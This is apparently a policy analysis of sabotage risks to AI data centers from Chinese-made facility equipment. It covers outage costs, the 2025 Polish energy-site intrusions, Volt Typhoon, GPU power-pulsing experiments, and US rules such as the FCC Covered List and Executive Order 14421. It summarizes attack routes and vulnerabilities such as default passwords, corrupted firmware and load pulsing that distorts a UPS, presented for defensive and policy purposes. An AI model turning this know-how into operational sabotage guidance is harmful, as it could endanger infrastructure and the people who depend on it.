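An attacker who reached the weights would still have to move a large amount of data. One terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, is a plausible size for a large model. Sending that much would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, nine days over a 10-megabit mobile connection, or more than three years over an old serial link between controllers at 76,800 bits per second. Building controllers normally send small readings, so a long upload from one should be easy to notice if anyone measures the traffic. Malicious software can also signal through small changes in a computer's power use or heat, but sending a terabyte that way would take about 250 years even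 at 1,000 bits per second.

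## What sabotage through facility equipment would achieve, and how it compares with other routes

Sabotage that stopped the reference site's computers for two hours would waste about half a million dollars of computing. If it destroyed equipment that took six months to replace, the loss could reach $920 million. No public evidence shows that a Chinese supplier has done either to a data center, and attackers have disrupted similar equipment by easier means. A supplier's access would be most useful to China in a war.

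### The cost of an outage

If a power cut comes at a random moment, the training lost since the last checkpoint is on average half the interval between checkpoints. The chips then do no useful work until training resumes, so

lost computing = *N* × (*τ* ÷ 2 + *R*),

where *N* is the number of accelerators (AI chips), *τ* is the number of hours between checkpoints and *R* is the number of hours until training resumes. With 70,000 chips, a checkpoint every half hour and a two-hour restart, the site loses

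70,000 × (0.25 + 2) = 157,500 accelerator-hours.

At an assumed $3 an hour for each chip, that is about $470,000. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) cites rental prices of $0.39 to $2.99 an hour for high-performance chips. At the lowest price, the loss would be about $61,000.

An attacker who struck just before a checkpoint would add only about $50,000 to the loss, while each extra hour of downtime adds $210,000. The causes in the table are examples, not estimates of how long each repair would take.

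| Time until training resumes | Example | Accelerator-hours lost | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | UPS units shut down and staff bypass them | 157,500 | $0.47 million |
| 10 hours | Attackers lock the cooling controllers | 717,500 | $2.2 million |
| 2 weeks | Server power supplies burn out and spares run short | 23.5 million | $71 million |
| 6 months | The site waits for large transformers | 307 million | $920 million |

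The six-month outage costs nearly 2,000 times as much as the two-hour one. An attacker could not cause the same loss by repeating short outages, because staff would disconnect the faulty equipment after the first few. The harm therefore depends mostly on how long the broken equipment takes to replace. A new controller might arrive in days, while a large transformer can take years, and the site's $2.6 billion of servers and networking equipment would sit idle in the meantime.

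The $920 million probably overstates the owner's loss. Part of the rental price pays for electricity that an idle site does not use, and the owner might move some chips to another building. If only one of three transformers failed, the site might also keep running at reduced power. If the servers and networking stay useful for five years, six idle months waste a tenth of their value. The loss by that measure is $260 million, which is still about 550 times the cost of the short outage.

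### The warnings from Gladstone AI and the American Security Project

The best-known warning is in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which says that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could close a $2 billion data center for more than six months. Harris and Harris work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security.

The estimate comes from two interviews. A special forces operator put the cost of the attack at under $20,000, and the data center's security chief put the recovery time at "A year? Six months at least." The published version withholds the method, so outsiders cannot check the cost. The recovery time is more plausible because it fits the long waits for electrical equipment.

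The passage describes a physical strike on the building, not tampering by a supplier. If the figures are right, they weaken the case that China would use a supplier, because a government that could do this much damage for $20,000 would not need a manufacturer's help. Harris and Harris also say that simple, cheap additions to the site could block the cheapest versions of the attack.

Harris and Harris's claims about suppliers have less support. They write that most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could serve as back doors, and that back-door electronics "are known to have been installed" in Chinese transformers. They appear to rely on a CBN News story for this and give no test results. The public has not seen the results for the transformer that went to Sandia either. They also argue that inspecting hardware is not enough, citing sabotage techniques whose details they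 withhold. Their most detailed example of a vulnerable part is a server chip from the Taiwanese company ASPEED, which is not facility equipment.

Others have overstated the brothers' claims. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo's story for TIME, said the brothers had heard about an attempted attack on an unnamed component of an AI data center that would have closed the site for months if it had succeeded. An Oligarch Watch article on xAI's Chinese transformers later cited this as a purported case of attackers using "mechanical components." Perrigo's account does not say that the component was mechanical or Chinese, or who attacked it.

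The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think tank report, warns that power, cooling, building and fire controls come from a few vendors with opaque supply chains, but gives no source for this. It also names two Chinese companies, Lingyi iTech and Feilong, as suppliers of liquid cooling technology, citing a Reuters story about Google's talks to buy cooling systems from Chinese firms. That story is evidence of trade but not of tampering, and the report describes no case of a hidden device.

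### One product at many sites

A better reason to take suppliers seriously is that one manufacturer may be able to reach many data centers at once. If customers install its updates automatically, a single harmful update could stop equipment at all their sites on the same day, whereas someone with explosives would have to attack each site separately.

If twenty data centers like the reference site lost power for two hours, they would together lose about $9.5 million of computing, or 1% of the cost of a six-month outage at one of them. The owners might also be unable to move urgent work to their other sites, which could have the same equipment. The grid would lose at least 2,400 MW of demand, compared with 1,500 MW in the Virginia incident.

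The cost grows much faster if the equipment breaks. Imagine that suppliers can replace the damaged parts at one site every two weeks. If the twenty failures happened years apart, each site would wait two weeks, for a total of 40 weeks of downtime. If they all happened together, the first site would wait two weeks and the last would wait 40, for a total of

2 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420 weeks.

At $3 per accelerator-hour, the loss rises from $1.4 billion to $14.8 billion. The manufacturer that caused the damage might also be the only source of compatible spare parts.

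China could lengthen these waits without tampering with equipment. Harris and Harris predict that China will quietly delay exports of generators and transformers to supply its own data centers first. It would be hard to prove that the delays were deliberate, because buyers already wait years and would probably blame high demand.

Whether a mass failure is realistic depends on how many AI sites share the same model of UPS or cooling unit and accept remote updates for it. Nobody seems to have published those figures. Sites that test updates before installing them, or block outside connections, could avoid the failure.

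### The attack on Polish energy sites

Many sites can fail together even when no manufacturer is hostile. On December 29, 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, every site had a FortiGate firewall, a US product, that accepted logins from the internet with only a password. Companies in the industry often reuse passwords, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to several sites. Many of the devices behind the firewalls still had their default passwords.

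The attackers loaded corrupted firmware onto Hitachi controllers, which then restarted endlessly. They also erased files on controllers from the Polish company Mikronika and locked the owners out of network devices from Taiwan's Moxa. Grid operators lost remote contact with the farms, but they kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the grid.

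Manufacturing Business Technology reports that the US agencies concluded default passwords are a weakness "not limited to specific vendors." Buying non-Chinese equipment would not have stopped this attack.

A hostile manufacturer would have one advantage over an outsider, because it signs its own updates and a signature check would not stop them. Newer versions of the Hitachi controllers can check an update's digital signature before installing it, but none of the affected sites had turned the check on. The check might have stopped an outsider, although a known flaw let attackers bypass it.

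The attackers also hit a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they took over a cellular router at a wind farm and used it to enter a private mobile network run by a grid company. There they found a controller at the heating plant that had a built-in modem and a default password. They used it to reach three Siemens controllers, which they stopped and locked with a new password.

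A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The incident resembles the attack people fear from hidden radios, but the modem involved was a standard part of a controller from the German company WAGO. A data center could have the same weakness if its batteries or generators use a private mobile network that lets any connected device contact the others.

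### Volt Typhoon

China has gained access to American infrastructure without relying on Chinese-made equipment. CISA (2024) and agencies from several allied countries warned that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, was entering US infrastructure networks to prepare for disruptive or destructive attacks "in the event of a major crisis or conflict." According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

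According to the Maryland Department of Information Technology (2024), the group exploited flaws in routers from the US company Cisco, hid behind hijacked routers too old to receive fixes, and used legitimate software tools to avoid notice. The American Security Project cites an FBI count of about 200 victims, including 13 gas pipeline operators. The hackers stayed in the systems of a small power and water utility in Massachusetts for ten months.

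Volt Typhoon is good evidence that the Chinese government wants to be able to disrupt American infrastructure in a war. It is weaker evidence of an interest in disrupting data centers, which are not among the victims the think tank names. Sabotaging a utility could still affect a data center that depends on it for power or cooling water, though backup generators would cover a short power cut.

### Exposure, retaliation and blame

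Sabotage through a supplier could cost China far more than a failed hacking campaign would. China exports $37.4 billion of power equipment a year. If proof of sabotage cut those exports by a tenth for one year, exporters would lose $3.7 billion in sales, about four times the value of the computing lost in six months at the reference site. The manufacturer of the sabotaged equipment might lose nearly all its foreign customers.

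The method would also probably work only once, because owners everywhere would disconnect that manufacturer's equipment afterward. A government therefore has a reason to save it for a crisis. But while it waits, customers may replace the equipment or block its connections, and the government cannot test a hidden function at a customer's site without risking discovery.

Deterrence depends on investigators finding out who was responsible. Harris and Harris recommend making attacks on data centers traceable, so that the US can credibly threaten to retaliate. Tracing the attack was difficult at the second Polish plant, where managers first blamed contractors working there. Resetting the Siemens controllers erased their logs, and the attackers had wrecked the WAGO controller they had used to get in. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day, and it needed more than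 three months to work out what had happened.

A harmful update from a manufacturer might be easier to trace, because it would carry the manufacturer's digital signature and other customers might have copies. But the signature would show only whose key signed the update. Another country could steal the key, or break into the company's update server, and let China take the blame.

An attacker also has to choose between doing more damage and staying hidden, because a cooling failure that looks like an accident at one site would no longer look like one if it happened at twenty sites on the same morning.

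### Harm from rented computing

A customer might be able to disturb a data center's power using only the computers it rents. Ji and colleagues made six Nvidia chip models switch rapidly between heavy work and near-idleness, which produced power swings at up to 6,000 cycles a second. The power draw of an A100, a data center chip, swung by 135 watts at 5,000 cycles a second. The technique requires no special privileges and would work regardless of who made the UPS.

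Their most alarming results come from simulations. One models a local power system with 1 MW of demand, about a quarter of it from AI chips. When 1,000 chips pulsed together and 90% of the power came from solar panels and similar local sources, the current's distortion (how far it departs from a smooth wave) reached 46.8%, against a guideline of 13%. A current that distorted would heat an ordinary wire about 22% more than an undistorted one (0.468<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.22).

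The system's damping ratio also fell to −0.27. A negative ratio means oscillations grow instead of dying away, which could cause protective relays to disconnect equipment.

The simulation assumes that all the chips pulse at exactly the same time. Ji and colleagues calculate that timing errors of about a ten-thousandth of a second would weaken a 2,000-cycle pulse by roughly 20%. In their published formula, the chips' demand swings 200 kW either side of 50 kW, so it falls below zero for part of each cycle. Real chips cannot send power back to the grid, so the simulation probably exaggerates the effect.

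The physical test used six chips in a system that drew about 8 kW. The servers' power supplies absorbed much of the fast pulsing, but the UPS turned some of the disturbance into slower distortion. The voltage ripple inside the UPS rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, which is above the recommended limit. The researchers do not report any shutdowns.

In another simulation, a model of Europe's transmission grid lost 81% of its load after an initial disturbance of 2% of total demand. On a grid carrying 300 gigawatts, a 2% disturbance would be 6 gigawatts, or the computing load of 60 reference sites.

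Renting 17,500 chips, a quarter of the reference site's total, would cost about $52,500 an hour at $3 each. A government could easily afford that, but it would have to find that many available chips at one site and would leave account records. The pulses might escape notice, because the rack-level power meters in the study took only one reading a second. The experiments show that a tenant can disturb a small UPS, but not that it can shut down a large data center.

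### Insiders, drones and propaganda

People with access to the building may not need to hack anything. Shah and Feldman (2026) point out in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that Chinese and American companies sometimes rent space in the same data center. A tenant or maintenance contractor could plant a spying device or swap a part. Shared data centers hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Oligarch Watch reports that xAI sued a former subcontractor, accusing him of photographing the inside of Colossus and posting the pictures online. A worker who can photograph equipment is often close enough to damage it, though the suit does not show that the subcontractor planned sabotage.

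Some attackers use force. On March 1, 2026, Iran used drones to strike three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. It also reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have used homemade explosives against generators and other outdoor equipment.

A rival can also try to stop a data center from opening. A six-month delay wastes as much computing as a six-month outage, unless the owner can use the chips elsewhere. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that the social network X found about 200 suspected Chinese accounts trying to turn Americans against AI data centers. That was 0.1% of the 200,000 suspected accounts it identified, though the number is little evidence of whether they changed anyone's mind. Harris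 and Harris, citing former counterintelligence and special operations personnel, also claim that Chinese entities secretly fund environmental lawsuits against data centers.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Public example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's update or hidden function | The manufacturer's help or control of its systems | Deye's inverter shutdown; no known data center case | Probably works only once |
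| Remote hacking | A weak password or unfixed flaw | Polish energy sites, 2025 | Effects vary from site to site |
| Rented computing | Thousands of chips at one site | Laboratory test with six chips | Unproven at full scale |
| Insider or contractor | Someone with access to the building | Alleged photography at Colossus | The person may be caught |
| Drones or explosives | Weapons within range | Amazon sites, 2026 | Hard to deny |
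| Propaganda or lawsuits | Accounts, money or local allies | Suspected Chinese accounts on X | Slow, with uncertain results |

### Who would sabotage a data center through a supplier

Criminals usually want money, and a stolen password gives them a quicker way to lock a site's controllers and demand a ransom. Violent protesters can reach an outdoor generator more easily than a firmware server. Russia and Iran cannot order a Chinese manufacturer to help them, though their hackers could break into its update system or exploit flaws in its products.

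China could order a supplier to sabotage its customers, but it has little reason to do so in peacetime. It would risk billions of dollars in exports just to shut down a few data centers. Spying through the same access is more plausible, because it breaks nothing and may go unnoticed.

China's calculation might change if its leaders believed that an American company was about to build an AI system powerful enough to give the US a lasting advantage. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might then steal the technology and sabotage the company in a way it could deny. This scenario is not evidence of a plan. If China did act, an apparently accidental fault at one important site would suit its purpose better than a mass shutdown.

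In a war, for example over Taiwan, China would care much less about losing exports or using a method that works only once. A Small Wars Journal article describes a Chinese military strategy called "systems destruction warfare," which aims to disable an enemy's decision-making networks before and during a conflict, and argues that AI systems are part of those networks. If US forces relied on a data center, even a two-hour outage could do harm that the $3 price does not reflect.

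Distance would also make remote access more valuable to China. Iran could reach data centers in the Gulf with drones, but China would find it much harder to strike one in Tennessee. Chinese commanders would probably use a supplier's access alongside intrusions like Volt Typhoon's, because they could not be sure an untested function would work.

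## Which facility equipment the rules restrict

No current US rule bans Chinese facility equipment from data centers in general. The rules restrict certain Chinese cameras, foreign-made mobile robots and foreign-made inverters that can feed the grid. An executive order signed in August 2026 could add the high-voltage equipment that connects a large site to the grid. The Energy Department has until December 24 to write the details. None of these measures clearly covers a data center's UPS, cooling equipment or building controllers.

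### The Commerce Department's shelved draft

The measure closest to a general restriction never took effect. Shah, a former Commerce Department official, and Feldman write that the department drafted limits on selling Chinese equipment for US data centers, and that the Trump administration shelved them in early 2026. The administration wanted to avoid antagonizing Beijing after a dispute over rare earths a few months earlier. A Reuters story republished by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, also describes the shelved restriction.

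Neither account lists the equipment the draft covered, so it may have been limited to servers and network gear. Shah and Feldman argue that the department could still use the same legal authority to ban equipment from adversary countries in data centers. They also want security standards for sites that house sensitive AI projects, including checks on incoming hardware.

### Inverters that can feed the grid

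In late July 2026, the FCC added foreign-produced inverters to its Covered List. It narrowed the entry on August 20, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) gives the new definition. A covered inverter must work in parallel with the public grid and "sometimes deliver power to the utility," and it must contain, or be able to accept, a part that allows remote communication or monitoring.

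The August version is stricter in one respect. It makes clear that wired connections such as Ethernet count, so an inverter with no radio can be on the list.

The July entry described inverters as devices that turn direct current into alternating current. A broad reading might have covered any conventional UPS with a remote connection, as well as any remotely connected variable-speed drive of the kind that runs many data center pumps and fans, because both contain inverters. The August version excludes them because they power equipment on the site and never feed the grid. It still covers the inverters in a battery energy storage system that sells power to the grid.

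The grid-interactive UPS that Mohammadi and colleagues describe is harder to classify. It probably meets the new definition if it can send battery power back to the grid, but probably not if it can only take the site's load off the grid. A manufacturer might therefore avoid the restriction by removing the export function but keeping the remote disconnect command, which is more dangerous to the data center.

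A product counts as foreign-produced unless it meets the government's "Buy American" test. To pass, it generally has to be made in the US, and domestic parts must make up more than 65% of the cost of its components. The FCC also exempts inverters that qualify for the 45X tax credit for US manufacturing. These tests concern where the product and its parts are made, so passing them doesn't show that anyone has checked the firmware.

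The Covered List also takes effect slowly, because models that already had FCC authorization in July remain legal to import and sell, and owners can keep the ones they have installed. A data center could therefore continue buying an older Chinese inverter as long as its maker produces it.

### Cameras, robots and listed components

Federal law bars agencies from buying Hikvision and Dahua cameras, and in 2022 the FCC stopped authorizing new models from either company for security uses. Neither measure generally requires private data centers to remove cameras they already own, though companies with federal contracts may not be allowed to use them.

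The FCC added foreign-produced mobile robots in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the entry covers networked robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds and can navigate at least partly on their own. It would include a robot that patrols a data center's fence, but it excludes fixed industrial robots. An earlier entry for routers covers only consumer devices intended mainly for homes, so it does not cover the industrial routers on a facility network.

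A separate rule covers parts inside other companies' products. According to Quinn's *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers*, the FCC adopted it on July 22, and it took effect on October 13. It blocks authorization for devices containing "logic-bearing" hardware, meaning parts that process data, from companies on the Covered List. It would likely block a Western-brand camera with a new Huawei processor, since Huawei is on the list. But a Chinese company that is not on the list can still supply the processor for a gateway or humidity sensor.

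### The draft on transceivers, and perhaps fans and meters

On August 4, 2026, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese optical transceivers. These devices turn electrical signals into light and back so data can travel through fiber-optic cables. They are network gear, not facility equipment, but the draft shows how the government might restrict other data center products.

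Four people told Reuters that the measure aimed to stop Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service, according to The Standard. Three of Reuters' sources said the FCC would ban all new foreign models and then exempt many suppliers from outside China, as it has done with other products. *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026) reports that three industry officials separately confirmed the discussions about the measure.

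The Yeshiva World's *SECURITY CRACKDOWN* cites Reuters and says the restrictions could cover cooling fans and power meters, but the Reuters text in The Standard mentions neither. The Yeshiva World also describes slow, costly and incomplete efforts to remove Chinese cooling equipment from US facilities, while the Reuters text uses almost the same words about Huawei's telecom equipment. The mention of fans and meters may come from a different version of the Reuters story or may be a mistake, so it is weak evidence that the FCC plans to restrict facility equipment.

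The FCC could probably restrict facility equipment. Quinn explains that its authority covers any device that emits radio-frequency energy, including digital electronics that do so only as a side effect. A networked power meter or the controller in a coolant distribution unit would likely qualify, but a pump with no electronics would not.

The administration still planned to go ahead with the transceiver measure, according to a November 18 Reuters story that AsiaOne republished as *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026). Officials had told Reuters in August that they hoped to publish the measure before the end of the year.

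### What Executive Order 14421 prohibits

President Trump signed the White House order *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) on August 26. Some law firms call it Executive Order 14420 in their notes, which was its number before the government changed it.

Headlines described the order as a ban, but it does not prohibit all Chinese grid equipment. Before a purchase becomes illegal, the Energy Secretary must determine that:

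1. the equipment, or an important part, program or service associated with it, comes from a company under the control or jurisdiction of a "Covered Foreign Entity"; and
2. the purchase poses an undue risk of sabotage, unauthorized access or supply disruption, or another serious threat to national security.

China meets the definition of a Covered Foreign Entity because it is under a US arms embargo. Martin (2026), in *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, counts 24 countries that meet the definition and says China is the only one that typically sells the US power industry a wide range of equipment.

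The order applies to purchases "initiated" after August 26, but it doesn't define the word. McGuireWoods points out that a contract signed before that date does not necessarily protect the buyer. This is a particular problem for transformer buyers, because transformers take so long to arrive. A developer could order one in October 2026 for delivery in 2028 and learn before it arrives that the purchase is illegal.

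The Energy Department may also set conditions for equipment already in use, including its isolation or removal. It must first consider reliability and whether safe replacements are available. National Law Review's *President Trump Reissues First-Term Executive Order Targeting Foreign-Produced Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026) questions whether the department can order the removal of equipment that a US utility owns outright. The emergency law behind the order covers property in which a foreign country or national still has an interest. A Chinese company's service contract might count as an interest, but a transformer bought years ago with no such contract might not be covered.

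The order also defines "foreign-produced" differently from the FCC, as equipment "not manufactured, produced, or assembled in the United States." Read literally, this definition lets a company avoid the purchase ban by assembling a battery system in Texas, even if all the cells and firmware come from China. National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) reports that the department has asked for comments on how to apply the definition, so the final rules may close this gap.

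The department published that request on September 9 and accepted comments until October 9, according to Mayer Brown's *Department Of Energy Issues Request For Information* (2026). The department does not appear to have issued the rules by mid-November.

The first version of this policy had little effect. Trump signed a similar order in May 2020, and that December the department used it to prohibit certain Chinese equipment that served critical defense facilities. The Biden administration revoked the prohibition in April 2021. The new rules could be just as narrow or much broader, because the 2026 order gives the department wide discretion.

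### Does the order cover a data center's UPS?

The order's definition of equipment seems to exclude the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) units in a large data center. It lists "uninterruptible power supply systems supporting critical infrastructure," but only among "items used in bulk-power system substations, control rooms, or power generating stations." A data center's electrical room is none of those places, even if the servers its UPS supports are critical infrastructure.

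The Energy Department has not confirmed this interpretation of the text. The main argument against it is that McGuireWoods lists UPS units among the 2026 order's additions, so the drafters chose to include them. But grid substations and control rooms also use UPS units, to keep relays and computers running in a blackout, so the addition makes sense even if the drafters were not thinking of data centers.

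Another clause supports the narrow reading by excluding items with "broader application beyond the bulk-power system" if those uses are unrelated to the order's security concerns. McGuireWoods likewise concludes that the order "does not broadly regulate all electrical equipment inside a data center." Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, is more cautious and says some data center UPS units, batteries, inverters and controls may raise direct questions.

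The same reading applies to backup generators and industrial controllers, which are also on the list. The order probably covers a generator at a power station that the grid relies on, but not one that serves a computer hall. An AI campus with its own power plant could have both kinds, especially if the plant sells electricity to the grid.

### Why the substation is a harder case

The reference site needs 120 to 140 MW, so it would connect to a transmission line through its own substation. The order covers transmission lines of 69 kilovolts or more, and its equipment list includes substation transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers. It therefore seems likely to cover the site's two or three large transformers.

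However, the order defines the bulk-power system as facilities "necessary for operating" a transmission network, plus the generation needed to keep it reliable. A substation that serves one customer at the end of a line may be needed only to operate that customer's site. The owner could also argue that the substation is part of local distribution, which the order excludes. Davis Wright Tremaine says the 69-kilovolt figure may not apply to equipment other than lines, and that some projects may need a separate analysis to find where the bulk-power system ends.

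Whether the order applies to equipment in the substation could depend on the substation's layout. If the transmission line passes through the substation on the way to other customers, a failed breaker could interrupt the network, and the order probably applies to that breaker. It is less clear whether the order applies to a transformer that only lowers the voltage for the data center. The order probably does not apply to the medium-voltage switchgear beyond that transformer or to the 50 or so smaller transformers beside the computer halls.

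So even a broad reading might cover only about three of the site's 53 transformers. Those few matter most, because most of the smaller ones are too simple for a remote attacker to misuse.

### Cost and delay

In Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos*, lawyers say the order could make power projects more expensive and slower to build. The research firm BloombergNEF expects it to delay or cancel some energy storage projects, according to Martucci (2026), *Trump grid order likely to cause energy storage delays, cancellations*. Batteries are the most exposed because no other supplier can match China's volume, according to a Rystad Energy analysis summarized in UA.News' *Rystad* (2026).

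Inverters should be easier to replace. Rystad Energy expects US factories to be able to make 126 GW of them a year by 2028, though some may still depend on foreign parts.

Delays for transformers could be very costly to individual sites. In Derentz, Willey and Bazilian (2026), in *What the US executive order on bulk-power systems gets right*, Bazilian cites waits of up to 210 weeks for large transformers in 2024 and prices four to six times those before 2022. At $3 an hour for each of its 70,000 chips, the reference site would lose about $35 million of computing for every week a restriction delayed its opening. That is about 75 times the $470,000 cost of a two-hour outage, which includes the training lost since the last checkpoint. Measured only by the computing lost, a one-week delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a six-month, $920 million outage by at least

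35 ÷ 920 ≈ 4 percentage points.

No public evidence shows that the risk from Chinese transformers is that high. The calculation leaves out any harm to the military or the wider grid, which is the government's main reason for acting. It also assumes the owner can't use the chips elsewhere while waiting.

Uncertainty can add costs before any rule takes effect. After the 2020 order, Martin writes, some investors and lenders required developers to pay for replacing any equipment the government might later prohibit. That requirement is still in many financing documents, although the government never fully implemented the order.

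The National Electrical Manufacturers Association welcomed the order, according to T&D World's *Trump Blocks Some Foreign-Made Grid Equipment in U.S. Citing ‘National Emergency’*. The association's members may gain sales if Chinese competitors lose access to the market, so its support is weak evidence that the order will improve security.

### Country or function?

Companies and other groups affected by the order also object to its focus on geography. Trabish (2026) reports in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* that many support the order's purpose but say the government should restrict equipment by what it can do instead of where it comes from. The objection has some merit because a device's country of manufacture is a poor guide to whether somebody can misuse it remotely.

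The order partly meets this objection because the Energy Department may consider firmware, maintenance and remote access when it assesses a purchase. It could use that power to leave simple equipment alone and concentrate on controls. Similarly, in his part of the article with Derentz and Bazilian, Willey recommends that the department focus on battery-management systems from adversary countries, because they contain parts that someone could manipulate remotely. He adds that batteries imported from allied countries often contain Chinese parts too.

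In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament voted to stop manufacturers in countries it considers a security threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and storage sites above 100 kilowatts. A large battery beside a data center would be far above that limit. The law still depends on the manufacturer's country, but it targets the connection a hostile supplier would need for remote control and lets owners keep the hardware. It would not stop a function already built into the equipment and set to run on a certain date, since that needs no connection.

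### Acting early, and China's response

The dispute over transceivers has raised the question of whether to act before US data centers become more dependent on Chinese suppliers, which also applies to facility equipment. Swarztrauber argues in *The Hidden Supply-Chain Risk Inside America’s AI Data Centers* that waiting would repeat the mistake the US made with Huawei. The government is still running a $5 billion program to replace Chinese equipment in telephone networks. He also points out that transceivers have firmware that a supplier could use to degrade or disable them. The same is true of UPS units and coolant distribution units.

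Technology companies say early action has drawbacks too. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* that Chinese companies make two-thirds of the world's optical transceivers and that American cloud companies could end up paying for a ban. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear* reports that an industry group warned a ban could halt data center construction. The group has an interest in cheap supplies, but The Standard cites a think tank report that found the two main American makers lack the scale to replace Chinese ones.

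Swarztrauber replies that US manufacturers are already expanding, and that the FCC's ban on foreign drones brought billions of dollars of investment into American factories. He attributes the figure to the FCC's chairman, who has a reason to present the ban as a success. Factories also need time to turn new investment into equipment. A ban on new models gives buyers some of that time because current models stay on sale.

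Derentz argues that the grid order should be the first step toward similar policies for other critical sectors. He cites the government's seizure of a Chinese-built transformer as a sign of how vulnerable energy infrastructure is, though officials have never published what they found in the transformer.

China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that the US should "stop smearing Chinese companies" and that China would take "all necessary measures" if American actions harmed its interests. The threat is credible because concern about Beijing's reaction already led the administration to shelve the Commerce draft. China could respond to a ban on its UPS units by withholding batteries or rare earths that US factories would need for building replacements.

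### Equipment that none of the rules reach

The table shows how the US measures apply to equipment at a private data center. The entries for the executive order are based on an interpretation of its text and could change when the Energy Department publishes its rules.

| Equipment | FCC inverter entry | Executive Order 14421 | Other US measures in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-voltage transformers and breakers | No | Possibly | None |
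| Smaller transformers and switchgear | No | Probably not | None |
| Conventional UPS and its batteries | No | Probably not | None |
| Grid-interactive UPS | New models that can feed the grid | Probably not | None |
| Battery energy storage system | New inverters that can feed the grid | Possibly, if it supports the transmission grid | None |
| Backup generators | No | Probably not | None |
| Coolant distribution units, chillers and pumps | No | No | None |
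| Cameras | No | No | Federal purchasing ban; no new Hikvision or Dahua models for security uses |
| Patrol robots | No | No | No new foreign-produced models |
| Building controllers, gateways and sensors | No | Probably not | No new models with processing parts from listed companies |

The FCC's component rule could also block new UPS units or cooling controllers that contain parts from a listed company and need FCC authorization. Otherwise, the reference site could buy all 44 of its UPS units and all 75 or so of its coolant distribution units from a single Chinese manufacturer and let that manufacturer update them remotely.

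## How operators can check, isolate and outlast distrusted equipment

An operator can make Chinese-made equipment much safer without replacing it. The cheapest effective steps are to close the manufacturer's remote connection and decide locally when to install updates. Neither stops a built-in radio or a function set to trigger on a certain date, so a site also needs cut-offs, manual switches and spares that work whatever the firmware does. Inspection is worth doing, but it gives little assurance about the next shipment or update.

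### What an inspector can find

Inspection starts with the documents. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (2026), in guidance written with agencies from six other countries, tells buyers to ask whether they know every technology in a product, because an undocumented device may change how the product connects to the outside world. Miller (2025), a consultant who used to audit the security of power companies, told USCC in *Written Testimony of Patrick C. Miller* that owners should isolate any device whose supplier will not provide a full list of its software components. But the supplier writes the list, so a dishonest one can leave something out.

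In a teardown, an inspector opens a unit, photographs or X-rays its circuit boards, and compares them with the design drawings or with another unit. This works well against tampering in transit, since an extra chip would appear in one unit and not in the others, but less well against the manufacturer, which could put the same part in every unit and in the drawings.

In a radio scan, the inspector switches the unit on in a shielded room and listens for transmissions. A cellular modem normally stays silent until it detects a phone mast, so the room needs a test transmitter that imitates one. Even then, the scan would miss a radio that the firmware keeps switched off.

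A quick way to check firmware is to calculate its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the one the manufacturer publishes. A match shows that no outsider has changed the code, but not that the manufacturer's own code is harmless. To check that, analysts have to take the program apart and look for unexpected commands or dates, which can take weeks for each version. They may still miss a back door that resembles a programming error.

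Inspectors can also run a sample with its clock set months or years ahead. This would expose a simple date trigger, but not a trigger based on operating hours or an unusual combination of readings.

### Why a clean sample clears so little

Suppose somebody has altered 1% of a manufacturer's units, and a laboratory opens 50 chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one altered unit is

1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 39%.

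This assumes that the inspectors recognize every altered unit they open. If they recognize only half, the chance of finding one falls to 22%. With perfect recognition, they would need to open 299 units to have a 95% chance.

Sampling works better against an attack meant to stop a whole site. The reference site has 44 UPS units and needs 40. To stop them all with altered hardware, an attacker would have to alter all 44, so any unit the owner opened would contain the evidence. Altering only five could leave the site one unit short, and opening five at random would then find at least one altered unit about 47% of the time. The owner should pick the units to open, because a seller could supply clean ones.

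A clean result applies only to the units examined and the firmware version they were running. Manufacturers change their parts suppliers between batches, and an update can replace the code in every unit overnight. Idaho National Laboratory's *Battery Energy Storage Systems Report* (2024) therefore recommends validating firmware at installation and again whenever it changes.

Simeon Gilding, who used to run signals intelligence and offensive cyber missions for Australia, has objected more broadly to relying on checks. His team asked what it could do if it had China's legal power to direct a supplier of 5G phone network equipment. It concluded that "no one would know and, if they did, we could plausibly deny our activities," according to Collins and Bronk (2025), in *AI Geoeconomics*.

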